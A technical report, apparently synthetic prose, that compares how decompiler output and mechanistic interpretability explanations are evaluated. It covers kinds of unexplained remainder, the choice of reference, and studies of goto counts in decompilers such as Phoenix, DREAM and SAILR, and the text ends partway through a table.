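# What decompiler evaluation suggests about measuring what interpretability leaves unexplained

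## Decompilers, interpretability and what each can leave out

A decompiler is a program that turns machine code, the compiled form of software that a processor runs, back into source code that a person can read. Security analysts use decompilers on malware and other programs whose source code they cannot get, mostly to find out what the program does or where its vulnerabilities are. The first decompilers date from the 1960s, when the aim was to move programs from one type of computer to another. Current research often mentions Hex-Rays, a commercial decompiler that came out in 2007, and Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency released as open source in 2019.

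Mechanistic interpretability, a younger field than decompilation, tries to explain in terms people can follow how a trained neural network, such as a language model, arrives at its outputs. Both fields start from something that wasn't written for people to read, and both produce explanations that can be incomplete or wrong without looking so. In this report, an explanation's *unexplained remainder* is everything about the system's behavior or mechanism that the explanation does not correctly account for. People who build decompilers have long faced the problem of measuring this remainder, while interpretability researchers came to it more recently and study systems that are harder to explain.

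### From source code to machine code and back

Suppose a programmer writes the following C function, which goes through a list of points and adds up the heights of those above ground.

```c
struct point { float x; float y; };

/* total height above ground */
float total_height(struct point *pts, long count) {
    float total = 0;
    for (long i = 0; i < count; i++) {
        if (pts[i].y > 0)
            total += pts[i].y;
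    }
    return total;
}
```

A compiler translates this into processor instructions and discards most of what made it readable. The comment disappears, and so do the names, unless the developer ships debugging information. The processor needs only locations, so `total` becomes a slot in memory or in the processor itself. The type `struct point` is reduced to arithmetic. Each point takes up eight bytes and its height starts four bytes in, so `pts[i].y` becomes "the number stored eight times i, plus four, bytes after the start of the list". The `for` and the `if` become comparisons followed by jumps, which are instructions to continue from elsewhere in the code. An optimizing compiler may also copy the whole function into the places that call it, or write out the loop body several times to save jumps. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) lists such optimizations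 among the things that obscure how a binary relates to its source.

*Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C* (Basque, Bajaj and colleagues, 2024) describes three phases of decompilation. In the first, control-flow graph recovery, the decompiler turns bytes into instructions, finds the start and end of each function, and represents the function as blocks of instructions connected by jumps. The example has six blocks: the set-up, the check for remaining points, the check on the height, the addition, the step to the next point and the return.

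Type inference then determines what type of data each location holds. Here the instructions load four-byte floating-point numbers at eight-byte intervals, which narrows the options, but nothing in the binary identifies the data as points. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (Chen, Lacomis and colleagues, 2021) gives a very similar example, in which the decompiler represents two points as two arrays of numbers called `v1` and `v2`. In a harder case from the same paper, a compiler adds an unused byte after a three-byte array so that the next variable lines up in memory, and the decompiler cannot distinguish this from a four-byte array whose last element the program never uses.

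The last phase, structuring, matches pieces of the graph against the shapes that C constructs leave behind. A diamond is usually an if-else, and a path that leads back to an earlier block is a loop. Where no known shape fits, many decompilers fall back on `goto`, a bare jump to a labelled line. The example is simple enough to need none, and a typical result would look roughly like this:

```c
float sub_1139(long a1, long a2) {
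    float v1 = 0;
    long v2 = 0;
    while (v2 < a2) {
        if (*(float *)(a1 + 8 * v2 + 4) > 0)
            v1 = v1 + *(float *)(a1 + 8 * v2 + 4);
        v2 = v2 + 1;
    }
    return v1;
}
```

The decompiled code does the same computation, and a patient reader can follow it. But the function's name has been replaced by its address, the list of points by a plain integer with offsets added to it, and the `for` loop by a `while` loop. *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019) shows a `for` loop and a `while` loop that compile to identical instructions, so a decompiler has to choose between them using rules of thumb about what looks natural. *SoK* (2026), a review of source recovery with language models, attributes the whole difficulty to the fact that different source programs can compile to the same binary. The practical aim is therefore a readable program that behaves the same and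 keeps as much of the source's structure as the binary still supports, rather than the original source.

### Looking inside a trained network

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network's developers design the training process but not the mechanisms that come out of it, which they almost never understand. After training, the developers have the parameters, which can number in the hundreds of billions, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering a network into breaking it into parts, hypothesizing what each part does, and testing the hypotheses.

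*Activations* are the numbers a network computes between input and output. When a language model processes the word "Paris", each layer produces a list of them, often thousands long. A *feature* is a direction or unit among those activations that researchers treat as one meaningful variable, such as a neuron in an image network that responds to cars.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't simply treat each neuron as one feature. The leading explanation is that networks store more features than they have neurons, which works as long as only a few features are active at once. Researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network, to separate these features. It approximates the activations as a sum of a small number of features from a large dictionary. For "Paris", it might return one feature for capital cities, one for France and a few dozen others,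 whose sum is close to the original activations but doesn't exactly match them.

A *transcoder* is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what a layer computes. It uses features to predict the layer's output from its input at "Paris", so the features can stand in for the layer. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, replaces the multilayer perceptrons (the parts that process each word position separately) of an 18-layer language model with a transcoder that spans layers. The method then draws an *attribution graph* for one prompt at a time, showing which features contributed to which others and to the output.

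A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behavior. For example, a few attention heads (the parts that move information between words) might carry a name from the start of a sentence to the point where the model repeats it. *Ablation* means replacing a component's signal with zero, an average, or its value on another input. If the model stops producing the name when a researcher replaces one head's signal with its average over many sentences, that head contributed to the behavior.

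### Network parameters as a compiled binary

The comparison between the two fields comes from interpretability research. In 2022, Chris Olah proposed in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that a network's parameters correspond to a program's binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the program, its activations to the contents of memory during a run, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable.

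Olah takes this seriously because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their dimension, so nobody can understand a language model by going through its behavior input by input. The same is true of an ordinary program, but reverse engineers can still understand one because its code is a finite description of all its behavior. They can make sense of the code because they can divide the program's memory into variables and reason about each one separately. Olah concludes that finding the network's equivalent of variables is arguably the central task of interpretability.

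The comparison is also weakest here. Most bytes in a computer's memory hold one thing each, but many neurons do not. Olah concedes that even defining "feature" is surprisingly hard. Defining it as a property of the input that people can put into words rules out features people don't understand, while defining it as any function of the input makes "car and cat" as good a feature as "car". A decompiler developer may well get a variable's type or boundaries wrong, but can usually assume that the program had variables.

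In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda shares notes on a call with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware. Nanda found the mindset familiar. Yona runs a program on many inputs, guesses how it works inside, and looks for inputs that would distinguish between the guesses. Unusual patterns also offer clues. For example, a block full of floating-point multiplication, called from code that handles images, is very likely decompressing them. Both fields use static analysis, which means reading the code or the weights, and dynamic analysis, which means observing the program or model as it runs. To find where a program rejects a false serial number, for instance, Yona would set a breakpoint on every call that opens a pop-up window and see which one triggers.

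Nanda was surprised by how little of a program an expert takes apart. Full decompilation is extremely hard and rarely the goal, and much of the skill is in finding the part that matters and leaving the rest alone. The notes record one big disanalogy between reverse engineering software and interpreting a neural network. Software stores images and other inputs in standard ways, so a reverse engineer knows roughly what to look for. With a network, a large part of the work is finding out how it represents anything.

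### Differences that matter for measurement

A binary usually comes from source code that a person wrote. Decompiler researchers constantly make use of this by compiling a program whose source they have, decompiling it, and comparing the result with the original. A trained network has no such source, apart from small ones that researchers construct from a known program. In a joint review by several laboratories, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath liken interpretability to biology because a model's mechanisms emerge without anyone programming them. One of Yona's tips is to think as the programmer would have, but a trained network had no programmer. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned addition with wraparound, as on a clock face. A person would add and carry, but the network had learned to use a Fourier transform, a decomposition into waves, and researchers understood this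 only in retrospect.

Machine instructions also have exact semantics. An instruction to add two numbers does what the processor's specification says, so researchers can prove things about a decompiler's work. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) describes one system, FoxDec, that verifies its control-flow graphs with a proof assistant. The arithmetic inside a network is just as exact, but features are an approximation that researchers fit on top of it. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in the small language model GPT-2 with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, performance fell by 10% with autoencoders trained on data for the task and by 40% with autoencoders trained on the full range of text. Changing a program's results that much would be a bug in a decompiler, but some loss of this kind is normal for a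 feature dictionary.

Another advantage of decompiled code is that researchers can recompile it and run it beside the original on the same inputs, but it often fails to build. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, could build Ghidra's output for 75% of 291 library functions from GitHub, and Hex-Rays' output for 81%. On 287 functions with disclosed vulnerabilities, which rely heavily on project-specific types, the rates were 30% for Ghidra and 23% for Hex-Rays. Hex-Rays' *Troubleshooting* page calls the shortfall deliberate, since the output is meant for quick human analysis.

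Most explanations of networks, unlike decompiled code, are not in a form that anyone could try to compile or run. A list of labelled features, or a diagram of a dozen attention heads, cannot take a prompt and return text. The replacement model in *Circuit Tracing* does run, but it replaces only the perceptrons and still uses the original attention heads. Researchers normally test a circuit inside the full model by ablating everything around it, so the result depends partly on what they substitute for the missing signals.

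### Four kinds of remainder

An explanation can leave things out in several ways, and a method that measures one kind of omission may miss the others. The four categories below are new to this report, and neither field uses these names.

The *marked remainder* is the part that the method flags as unexplained. When Ghidra cannot determine the type of a four-byte value, it writes `undefined4`, so readers can see the gap. The counterpart in an attribution graph is the error node, which represents whatever the features do not reconstruct.

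The *hidden remainder*, the part that an explanation appears to cover but gets wrong or obscures, is more dangerous. Hex-Rays' *FAQ* describes how this can happen in ordinary use. If the decompiler wrongly infers that a function takes no arguments, it treats the code that computes those arguments as useless and drops it, and the output gives no sign that anything is missing. In neural networks, Sharkey and colleagues illustrate *feature absorption* with a feature that responds to words beginning with "e", except "elephant", which a separate elephant feature has taken over. The label "begins with e" looks right on nearly every example a researcher is likely to check.

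The *untested remainder* is behavior on inputs for which nobody checked the explanation. `decode6`, a function in a common decompiler benchmark, sorts positions into bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end. None of the benchmark's ten tests for it reaches the last band. SK2Decompile, a tool that has a language model rewrite Hex-Rays' output, produced a version that passed all ten. Liu and colleagues then ran that version on 100 inputs of their own, and it matched the original on 70. For neural networks, *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* is unusually explicit about the limits of its evidence, which comes from short factual prompts on one small model. It makes no claim about long chains of reasoning or adversarial inputs.

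The *unattempted remainder* consists of cases or components that drop out before or during the analysis. Hex-Rays does not decompile functions that need more than a megabyte of stack memory, and it ignores exception-handling code in the functions it does decompile. The probe-prompting work does not explicitly model attention routing, which determines which earlier words each position draws on. Following Yona's advice to leave most of a program alone produces this kind of remainder on purpose, which is fine as long as the analyst tells the reader what they skipped.

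The boundaries between these kinds are not fixed. The fault in `decode6` was part of the benchmark's untested remainder until someone ran more inputs, which made it a known error. It is more worrying when a marked gap becomes a hidden one. Liu and colleagues found that all but one of the language-model tools that rewrite decompiler output removed between 40% and 98% of its placeholders. The tools have to replace those placeholders with information that the binary does not contain. Given the decompiled function above, such a tool might well replace `a1 + 8 * v2 + 4` with `items[v2].price`, which is much easier to read but wrong, because the function adds up heights.

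## Choosing what an explanation is compared with

To measure what an explanation leaves out, we first have to choose what to compare it with, which is called the *reference*. The reference might be the original source code, the original behavior, or a reader's success at a task. An explanation can match one reference well and fail badly on another. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a small function called `nested_if_deep`, which takes five integers, checks in order whether each is greater than zero, and returns the position of the first one that isn't.

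The open-source tool angr decompiles this function into a chain of conditions that is easier to follow than the original. But angr declares the five numbers as `unsigned`, a type that cannot hold negative values. A -1 stored in such a variable becomes 4,294,967,295, which is greater than zero, so the check passes when it should fail. Ghidra's version is ugly, with a side effect hidden inside a condition and the line `return (0 < e) + 4`, which adds the result of a comparison to a number. But it gives the right answer on every test input, including the negative ones.

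Someone grading the two versions on readability would choose angr's, but testing them on negative numbers would favor Ghidra's. A test using only positive numbers would not distinguish them.

### References for decompiled code

The strictest reference is the binary itself. If decompiled code compiles to the same bytes as the original program, it does everything the original does, bugs included, and nobody has to pick test inputs. Schulte, Ruchti and colleagues, in *Evolving Byte-Equivalent Decompilation from "Big Code"*, built a tool that searches for such code. It first assembles candidate programs from a database of human-written code and, optionally, Hex-Rays' output. It then compiles each candidate and compares the resulting instructions with the target's, ignoring padding and shifted addresses. The tool tends to keep candidates that match parts of the target that others miss, and it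 mutates and recombines them, mostly at the lines that still compile to the wrong instructions.

When the search doesn't find an exact match, the tool can still mark the source lines responsible, using debugging information from the recompilation to trace mismatched instructions back to them. On unoptimized binaries it marked 8.6% of lines when it started from Hex-Rays' output and 11.8% when it didn't. An analyst can work from the unmarked source and go back to the machine code only for the marked lines. Few decompilers have such a firm basis for marking lines, although the link between instructions and lines is incomplete for optimized code.

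To get this guarantee, the analyst has to know which compiler and settings produced the binary, and the search may take more than 130,000 evaluations for one program. Schulte and colleagues tried the tool on 19 teaching programs, none longer than 88 lines, and it could not yet handle C structures. It found a full match for four programs on its own and for ten with Hex-Rays' help. For six of those ten, the starting population already contained a match at one of the two optimization settings.

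A near match is much less useful than a full one. One of the test programs prints its command-line arguments and then a list of four US states. On optimized builds of this program, the search matched 98% to 99% of the instructions. The evolved code prints the states correctly, but instead of each argument it prints the program's own name. It also prints the states with four separate print statements where the programmer wrote a loop, because the optimizing compiler turns both into the same instructions.

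Those four print statements would count as an error if the output were compared with the original source. Whether they should depends on the purpose. Basque and colleagues argue for measuring closeness to the source when the aim is to recover the structure the programmer wrote. This comparison shows whether a decompiler recovered the types, names and loops, and it doesn't require the decompiled code to run. But analysts who lack the source can't use it, and the reference itself may be wrong. Abusabha and Hwang point out that many studies take the true types and names from debugging information, which is often incomplete or inaccurate in optimized binaries.

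Most people who ask whether decompiled code is correct are asking about its behavior. The strictest standard is *semantic equivalence*, which means that two programs give the same observable behavior on every input in a stated domain. Tests establish less because they cover only the inputs someone chose, and the decompiled code has to compile before it can be tested. DecompileBench compiles and tests decompiled functions from real programs. DEBENCH uses 240 small test functions in eight source files and compiles each file in 80 ways, which gives 640 binaries. Five decompilers process the binaries, a language model repairs the output for up to 50 rounds, and the rebuilt program then runs beside the original.

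With GLM-4.7, one of the repair models, 1,945 of the 3,200 outputs became working binaries. Only 24 of those printed exactly what the original printed, and another 305 matched in part. Exact match is a strict test, because each file contains between 12 and 48 functions and one wrong function prevents a match. When Liu, Huang and colleagues compared individual function calls, 78.5% had matching inputs and outputs. This test is lenient, because it leaves out every program that crashed or otherwise produced no calls to compare.

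Successful recompilation is a much weaker reference. It proves that a compiler accepts the code, which matters to someone who wants to patch a program or run source-analysis tools on it. But Magin, Wache and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Evaluation of Software Understanding*, point out that a "decompiler" would pass every time if it always returned a program printing "hello world". If a language model repairs the code first, the score also depends on which model is used. In DEBENCH, the success rate across all five decompilers was 63% with the best of three repair models and 36% with the worst.

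Textual similarity is even easier to measure. Measures such as edit distance and BLEU, which came from machine translation, count how much wording two texts share, and CodeBLEU adds comparisons of syntax and data flow. They work on code that doesn't compile. But changing `int` to `unsigned int`, which hardly alters the text, was enough to break `nested_if_deep`.

Researchers can measure readability without a compiler and, in some versions, without the source. They count features such as gotos and casts, ask users for ratings, or have a language model grade the code. In DEBENCH, three language models graded the code with the source beside it. Their readability scores identified the better tools fairly well, as Hex-Rays and Ghidra led on readability, recompilation and behavior. But the scores were a poor guide to much else, including how behavior varied with the compiler. For every tool, programs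 built with the compilers GCC and Clang scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale, yet after repair, 26.5% of the Clang programs reproduced at least part of the original output, compared with 10.2% of the GCC programs.

None of these references involves watching anyone use the output. Abusabha and Hwang summarize a user study of the decompiler DREAM++ in which researchers gave participants reverse-engineering tasks and recorded how many they solved, how long they took and what errors they made. Magin and colleagues would ideally go further and run controlled experiments with the people responsible for deploying software, but they consider this infeasible for most researchers. Such a study needs many participants, some of its questions (such as whether anyone will exploit the program) take years to resolve, and professionals may refuse to let a researcher assign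 their tools at random.

Their cheaper substitute is a multiple-choice test. In a pilot on ten Objective-C projects, they removed the method names, decompiled the code, and asked language models to pick each function's original name from seven options. The wrong options were real names of other functions with the same number of parameters. DeepSeek V3 chose correctly 77.5% of the time with Ghidra's default analysis and 95.0% with an analysis adapted to Objective-C. A much smaller model, Devstral, improved from 56.6% to 75.7%. Only the analysis changed, so it must have caused the improvement, although people might benefit more or less than language models did. The test also measures success at only one task, so it can miss errors. For example, a reader would probably recognize `nested_if_deep` from angr's version even though its types are wrong.

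### What studies use, and what one study found in its own metrics

Shimane and colleagues recorded the kinds of evidence used in 116 studies that apply machine learning to decompilation. Many studies used more than one kind. Researchers matched single items, such as a type or a function name, against an answer key in 89 studies, measured similarity to a reference text in 37, and ran the code in 25. They used judgments by people or language models in 21 studies, checked whether a compiler or other tool accepted the output in 18, and tested whether the output was useful for a later task in 16. They checked equivalence or some other formal property in only six.

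The preference for matching single items is reasonable up to a point, since a study that predicts variable names ought to compare names. It becomes a problem when a reader takes a high score to mean that the whole decompiled program is right. Abusabha and Hwang reviewed 66 studies and found only one measure designed specifically for decompiler output, a measure of readability. Researchers borrowed the rest from other fields.

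Abualazm, Aboelhassan and Wassal (2026) audited their own measurements in *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries*. They had used 154 programming tasks to test language models that turn machine code back into Dart, the language of Google's Flutter app toolkit. They found that 12 of the reference solutions failed their own tests. Removing these and tasks with other defects left 141 sound tasks.

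On those 141 tasks, three separately trained models wrote ten candidates per task, and the researchers scored the same candidates for similarity, compilation and test results. The best CodeBLEU score on a task correlated with passing the tests at only 0.22 to 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For compilation the correlation was below 0.1, largely because nearly every task had at least one candidate that compiled. Of the candidates that compiled, 21% to 23% passed the tests.

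The results from running the code had a problem too, because the models had received descriptive function names along with the machine code, and a name like `isPrime` almost describes the task. When Abualazm and colleagues removed the names and related clues but kept the types and instructions, the number of solved tasks fell from 42 to 7, while the share of candidates that compiled rose from 77% to 85%. A model with no decompilation training solved 36 tasks when given the descriptive signatures but no machine code.

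Another experiment kept the names but gave the model the machine code from a different task. The model solved 42 tasks with the wrong code and 37 with the correct code, a difference that chance could explain. These experiments used a single training run and random seed, and they don't prove that the model ignored the machine code, but they do mean that passing a test was poor evidence that the model had used it. The tests correctly measured whether the model's output worked, but showing that the model had recovered it from the binary required a comparison with a model that wasn't given the binary.

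### References for a neural network

Interpretability has no equivalent of checking for identical bytes, because no compiler turns an explanation back into a network's weights. Identical weights would be an odd target anyway, since renumbering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but leaves the outputs exactly the same. Nearly all networks also lack a source program, so researchers have to choose among five other references.

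If an explanation can run, either by itself or as a circuit inside the ablated model, researchers can compare its outputs with the full model's. Faithfulness scores do this for circuits. A good score shows that the proposed parts are enough to produce the behavior on the tested inputs, given what the researchers substituted for the other parts. Such scores are fairly easy to obtain, but they don't show how the parts produce the behavior.

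An explanation can also be required to match the network's response to interventions, which means predicting what happens when someone changes a value inside the network. For example, if a circuit carries a name through a sentence, replacing its signal with the one from a sentence about somebody else should make the model produce the other name. This takes more work because the researcher has to say which part of the network corresponds to each step of the explanation and run a separate experiment for each.

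Most readers assume that an explanation describes *the same mechanism* the network uses, so that the explanation's steps are the steps the network goes through. Unless the network's program is known, researchers have to infer the mechanism, mostly from interventions.

An explanation in words can be tested by whether a person or a language model who reads it correctly predicts what the network will do on new inputs. The Dart result is a reason for caution here. Given an explanation of how a model completes "The capital of France is", a reader will predict "Paris" whether the explanation is right or wrong. The useful measure is therefore how much better readers predict with the explanation than without it. Magin and colleagues insist on a baseline for the same reason.

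*Usefulness for a task.* A developer might want to find out why a model fails on certain prompts, or to remove a behavior without damaging others. An explanation can be useful for this even if parts of it are wrong, so its usefulness is weak evidence that it is right. Usefulness is also the most expensive of the five to measure if the users are people.

### Many programs, one behavior

Matching outputs do not prove a mechanism, even when the match is perfect. One example is addition on a clock face with hours from 0 to 11, where 9 + 5 makes 2. There are only 144 pairs of hours, so a researcher can check them all, and at least three programs get every pair right. One looks up the answer in a table with 144 entries. Another adds the two numbers and subtracts 12 if the sum is 12 or more. A third turns a clock hand 30 degrees per hour, first for one number and then for the other, and reads off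 where the hand stops. The small network that Sharkey and colleagues describe, which used a Fourier transform, is closest to the third program.

Testing more outputs cannot separate these programs, because there are no inputs left on which they could differ, but an intervention might. The subtracting program must check whether the sum has reached 12. If a network works this way, a researcher could copy the signal that carries the result of this check from a run on 1 + 1 into a run on 9 + 5, which should prevent the subtraction and make the answer wrong. The clock hand has no such signal. Failing to find the signal is weaker evidence than finding it, since the researcher may have looked in the wrong place. Two programs that agree under every intervention tried so far can also still differ in a step that nobody has altered.

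Which program the network is running matters to someone who wants to edit it, because changing one entry in a table affects one sum, while changing how far the hand turns affects many. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants the right hour. Decompiler users usually have an easier choice, because any source program that compiles to the same binary correctly describes what the processor will do, and for most purposes all such programs are equally good.

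### Letting the claim fix the reference

The rule is to write down the claim first and then choose the reference that could prove it wrong. The table applies this rule to six claims.

| Claim | Compare with | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This decompiled function can replace the original | The original's behavior, including on edge cases such as negative numbers | An input on which the two differ |
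| The programmer wrote a loop here | The original source | Source code with no loop at that point |
| This analysis helps people understand binaries | People's success with a baseline tool | No improvement over the baseline |
| These attention heads are enough to produce the name | The full model's output, with everything else ablated | The model no longer produces the name |
| The network adds, then subtracts 12 if needed | The network's response to interventions on each step | Blocking the proposed subtraction leaves the answer unchanged |
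| This feature responds to words beginning with "e" | The feature's activity on new text | No response to "elephant" |

Sometimes the right reference is unavailable because the source code is gone or a user study would cost too much. Researchers then have to limit their claims to what the available reference can support. A researcher who has only compared outputs can report that a circuit reproduces the model's answers on a given set of prompts, but not that the model uses that circuit to produce them.

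## Counting gotos and checking what replaced them

Decompiler researchers have studied the goto more than any other mark. For years they compared tools by how many gotos each produced, and some built tools that produced none. Later work found that the code replacing those gotos was often less like the original source code than the gotos had been.

### Where gotos come from

A structuring algorithm matches blocks against its patterns from the inside out. After writing a group of blocks as a C construct, it treats the group as a single block. In `total_height`, the check on the height and the addition match an `if`. Once these are a single block, that block and the ones around it match a loop. The algorithm finishes when the whole function is one block.

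When no remaining part of the control-flow graph matches a pattern, many decompilers remove one jump from the graph and write a `goto` in its place, after which the rest may match again. The code still behaves correctly because the goto has the same target as the jump. But the goto marks a place where the decompiler found no structure, much as an error node marks computation that an attribution graph leaves unexplained. *No More Gotos* (Yakdan, Eschweiler and colleagues, 2015) counts gotos for this reason, treating each one as a failure to find a better way of expressing the control flow.

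The mark is ambiguous, though, because programmers also write gotos, for example to jump to clean-up code at the end of a function. A *spurious goto*, one that the original source did not contain, looks the same in the decompiled code as one the programmer wrote.

A decompiler can also avoid the goto. *SoK: No Goto, No Cry?* (Behner, Enders and Padilla, 2025) describes three ways to do this: copying code, repeating conditions, and adding variables that record where the program should go next. In one of its examples, the program has to leave two nested loops at once. Ghidra does this with one goto. DREAM, a research decompiler, sets an `exit` variable before leaving the inner loop and checks it in the outer one, which Behner and colleagues consider a much worse fit. They also point out that each alternative, used heavily enough, can handle practically any control flow. A developer can therefore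 get to zero gotos whether or not the tool has recovered anything.

### From fewer gotos to none

Phoenix, a research decompiler designed to produce fewer gotos, removes a jump only when no pattern matches anywhere in the function. In *Native x86 Decompilation using Semantics-Preserving Structural Analysis and Iterative Control-Flow Structuring*, Schwartz, Lee and colleagues (2013) tested it on 107 programs from coreutils, a standard set of small Unix tools, and reported that it recovered 30 times more structure than earlier published algorithms.

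Their goto counts covered only functions whose decompiled code could be recompiled. Yakdan and colleagues recounted without this restriction and found that nearly all the gotos were in the functions it had excluded. In the 785 distinct functions that did recompile, Phoenix produced 31 gotos and Hex-Rays 28. In all 1,821 distinct functions that the compared tools could decompile, the totals were 4,231 and 2,949.

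DREAM, which Yakdan and colleagues introduced in the same paper, writes no gotos. For each block in a region without loops, it works out the full condition under which the program reaches that block. It writes the blocks in order, each inside an `if` with its own condition, and then simplifies the result, for instance by combining two blocks with opposite conditions into an if-else. If the program might change a variable between two uses of the same condition, DREAM stores the first result and reuses it.

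For one test function with a loop whose limit depends on a variable, Hex-Rays needs two gotos, one out of the loop and one back in, while DREAM writes a single `while` loop. To check correctness, the researchers restructured 1,530 functions from the coreutils source code, put them back into the programs and ran the coreutils test suite. It passed, so the algorithm preserved behavior as far as the tests could detect. But the algorithm also removed all 129 gotos in the original functions, which programmers had written on purpose.

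*A Comb for Decompiled C Code* (Gussoni, Di Federico and colleagues, 2020) sets the same target for the decompiler rev.ng, which removes gotos mainly by copying code. The commercial tool Binary Ninja later adopted a compromise, an algorithm designed to avoid gotos where the compiler has made several paths share code, but which can still fall back on them (Binary Ninja, 2024).

Basque and colleagues argue that a decompiler that aims to recover the source should keep the gotos the source contained and remove only the spurious ones, rather than aim for zero. Their algorithm, SAILR, is part of angr's decompiler and tries to undo the compiler optimizations that cause spurious gotos.

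### One function, three decompilations

Their main example is a function based on the Linux kernel's job scheduler. With shorter names and without its last lines, the source looks like this:

```c
if (more && fast) {
    finish();
    if (early) goto cleanup;
    start();
}
refresh();
if (fast) unlock();
cleanup:
finish();
```

If the program gets as far as `start()`, then `fast` must be true, so the later check on `fast` is bound to succeed. The compiler GCC saves that check by placing a second copy of `refresh()` right after `start()` and jumping from there straight to `unlock()`. This optimization is called *jump threading*. Phoenix reproduces the result faithfully:

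```c
if (more && fast) {
    finish();
    if (early) goto A;
    start();
    refresh();
    goto B;
}
refresh();
if (!fast) goto A;
B: unlock();
A: finish();
```

The first goto is the programmer's. The other two are spurious, one because of jump threading and the other because Phoenix lacks a pattern for that kind of `if`. DREAM avoids all three:

```c
if (more && fast) {
    finish();
    if (!early) {
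        start();
        refresh();
    }
}
if (!more || !fast) refresh();
if (fast && (!more || !early)) unlock();
finish();
```

SAILR identifies the two calls to `refresh()` as copies, merges them and restores the check on `fast`. Its output has the same structure as the source, including the one goto.

Basque and colleagues compare the versions using *graph edit distance*, the smallest number of node and edge changes that turn one graph into another. The graphs are the control-flow graphs of the source and the decompiled code. The table also gives cyclomatic complexity, an older measure that counts independent paths through a function.

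| Version | Gotos | Cyclomatic complexity | Graph edit distance to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| SAILR | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Phoenix | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| DREAM | 0 | 9 | 21 |

DREAM ranks first by goto count and Phoenix last, but Phoenix's output is much closer to what the programmer wrote. All three versions do the same thing when they run, but to find out when `unlock()` runs in DREAM's version, a reader has to work through `fast && (!more || !early)`, a condition that appears nowhere in the source. Nothing in the output shows that DREAM added this condition, whereas Phoenix's output marks the gap in the structure it recovered.

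### What replaced the gotos in 7,355 functions

A single example could be unusually favorable to SAILR, so Basque and colleagues also compared the tools on 7,355 functions from 26 popular Debian Linux packages, leaving out functions that any tool failed on. They could not run the original Phoenix, DREAM or rev.ng properly, so they reimplemented all three algorithms in angr. They counted gotos, Boolean operators (such as "and" and "or") and function calls.

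| Version | Gotos | Boolean operators | Function calls | Average distance to the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1,367 | 6,180 | 53,995 | 0 |
| SAILR | 2,673 | 3,980 | 52,558 | 22.64 |
| Hex-Rays | 6,115 | 4,279 | 52,508 | 22.52 |
| Ghidra | 6,575 | 4,850 | 53,202 | 25.50 |
| Phoenix | 8,497 | 2,685 | 51,167 | 22.64 |
| DREAM | 0 | 43,661 | 51,204 | 45.99 |
| rev.ng | 0 | 2,003 | 166,798 | 71.29 |

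DREAM's output contained seven times as many Boolean operators as the programmers' code. Phoenix is a good baseline for DREAM because both algorithms ran inside the same decompiler on the same functions. Compared with Phoenix, DREAM added almost five Boolean operators for every goto it avoided. rev.ng replaced gotos by copying code, and the copied blocks included function calls, so the number of calls tripled.

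Each of these drawbacks shows up in only one column. rev.ng's output has fewer Boolean operators than the source, so someone who checked it for complicated conditions might conclude that the output was simpler. Checking DREAM's output for copied code would reveal nothing unusual. Both tools also add variables, which no column counts directly.

Removing gotos can also cause a tool to produce no output. Behner and colleagues ran ten decompilers on 1,000 functions from malware. DREAM failed on 20.8% of them, about twice the rate of Phoenix and SAILR. The researchers explain that without gotos or copied code, DREAM sometimes has to structure more than 100 blocks at once, and the conditions become too long to compute.

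SAILR sometimes hides structure as well. One of Behner and colleagues' test functions contains a `switch`, the C construct for choosing among several cases. Hex-Rays recovers part of it and uses gotos for the default case. SAILR avoids gotos by copying the default case and the return statement, and it puts one of the cases outside the `switch`. A reader would have no reason to suspect that the programmer wrote a single `switch`. The decompiler dewolf, which builds on DREAM's approach, recovers the whole `switch`.

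Basque and colleagues describe a rarer problem that affects every pattern-based decompiler. Several optimizations in a row can produce a graph that happens to match a known pattern. The decompiler then outputs clean code with no goto but the wrong structure. Counting gotos can't detect this error, because the decompiler found a match and didn't emit one.

### Which gotos are the programmer's

SAILR produces 2,673 gotos, 1,306 more than the source contains, so at least 1,306 of them must be spurious. The true number could be much higher, because SAILR may also have dropped some of the programmers' gotos.

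On unoptimized code, SAILR removed gotos that the programmer had written. Basque and colleagues compiled 5,752 functions with optimization turned off. The source contained 1,000 gotos and SAILR's output contained 426, so at least 574 of the original gotos were missing. Hex-Rays's output contained 652. A likely cause in SAILR's case is a step that copies the code a goto leads to, up to a limit, to undo optimizations that merge code. This step starts from every goto it finds, including the programmer's.

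Basque and colleagues write that an ideal decompiler's output would have the same number of gotos as the source and a distance of zero. The first condition is weak by itself, since a tool could lose half of the real gotos, add as many spurious ones and still match the total. It would be better to match individual gotos and report how many the tool kept, lost and added. To compute distances, the researchers had already recorded which source line each machine instruction came from, and they could probably have used the same records to match gotos.

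### Tracing gotos to the compiler

Before building SAILR, Basque and colleagues investigated why spurious gotos occur. They compiled coreutils with GCC at O2, a common optimization level, and decompiled 1,150 distinct functions with Hex-Rays. The output contained 3,002 gotos.

GCC optimizes a program in a series of passes and can save the program after each one. When a function had gotos in its decompiled code but not in its source, the researchers searched the saved versions for the pass that had introduced the problem. They switched that optimization off, compiled and decompiled the program again, and checked whether the gotos disappeared. Some optimizations could only be switched off completely through undocumented developer options.

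The table shows how many gotos remained as they switched off one optimization after another.

| Also switched off | Gotos left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,002 |
| Jump threading | 2,121 |
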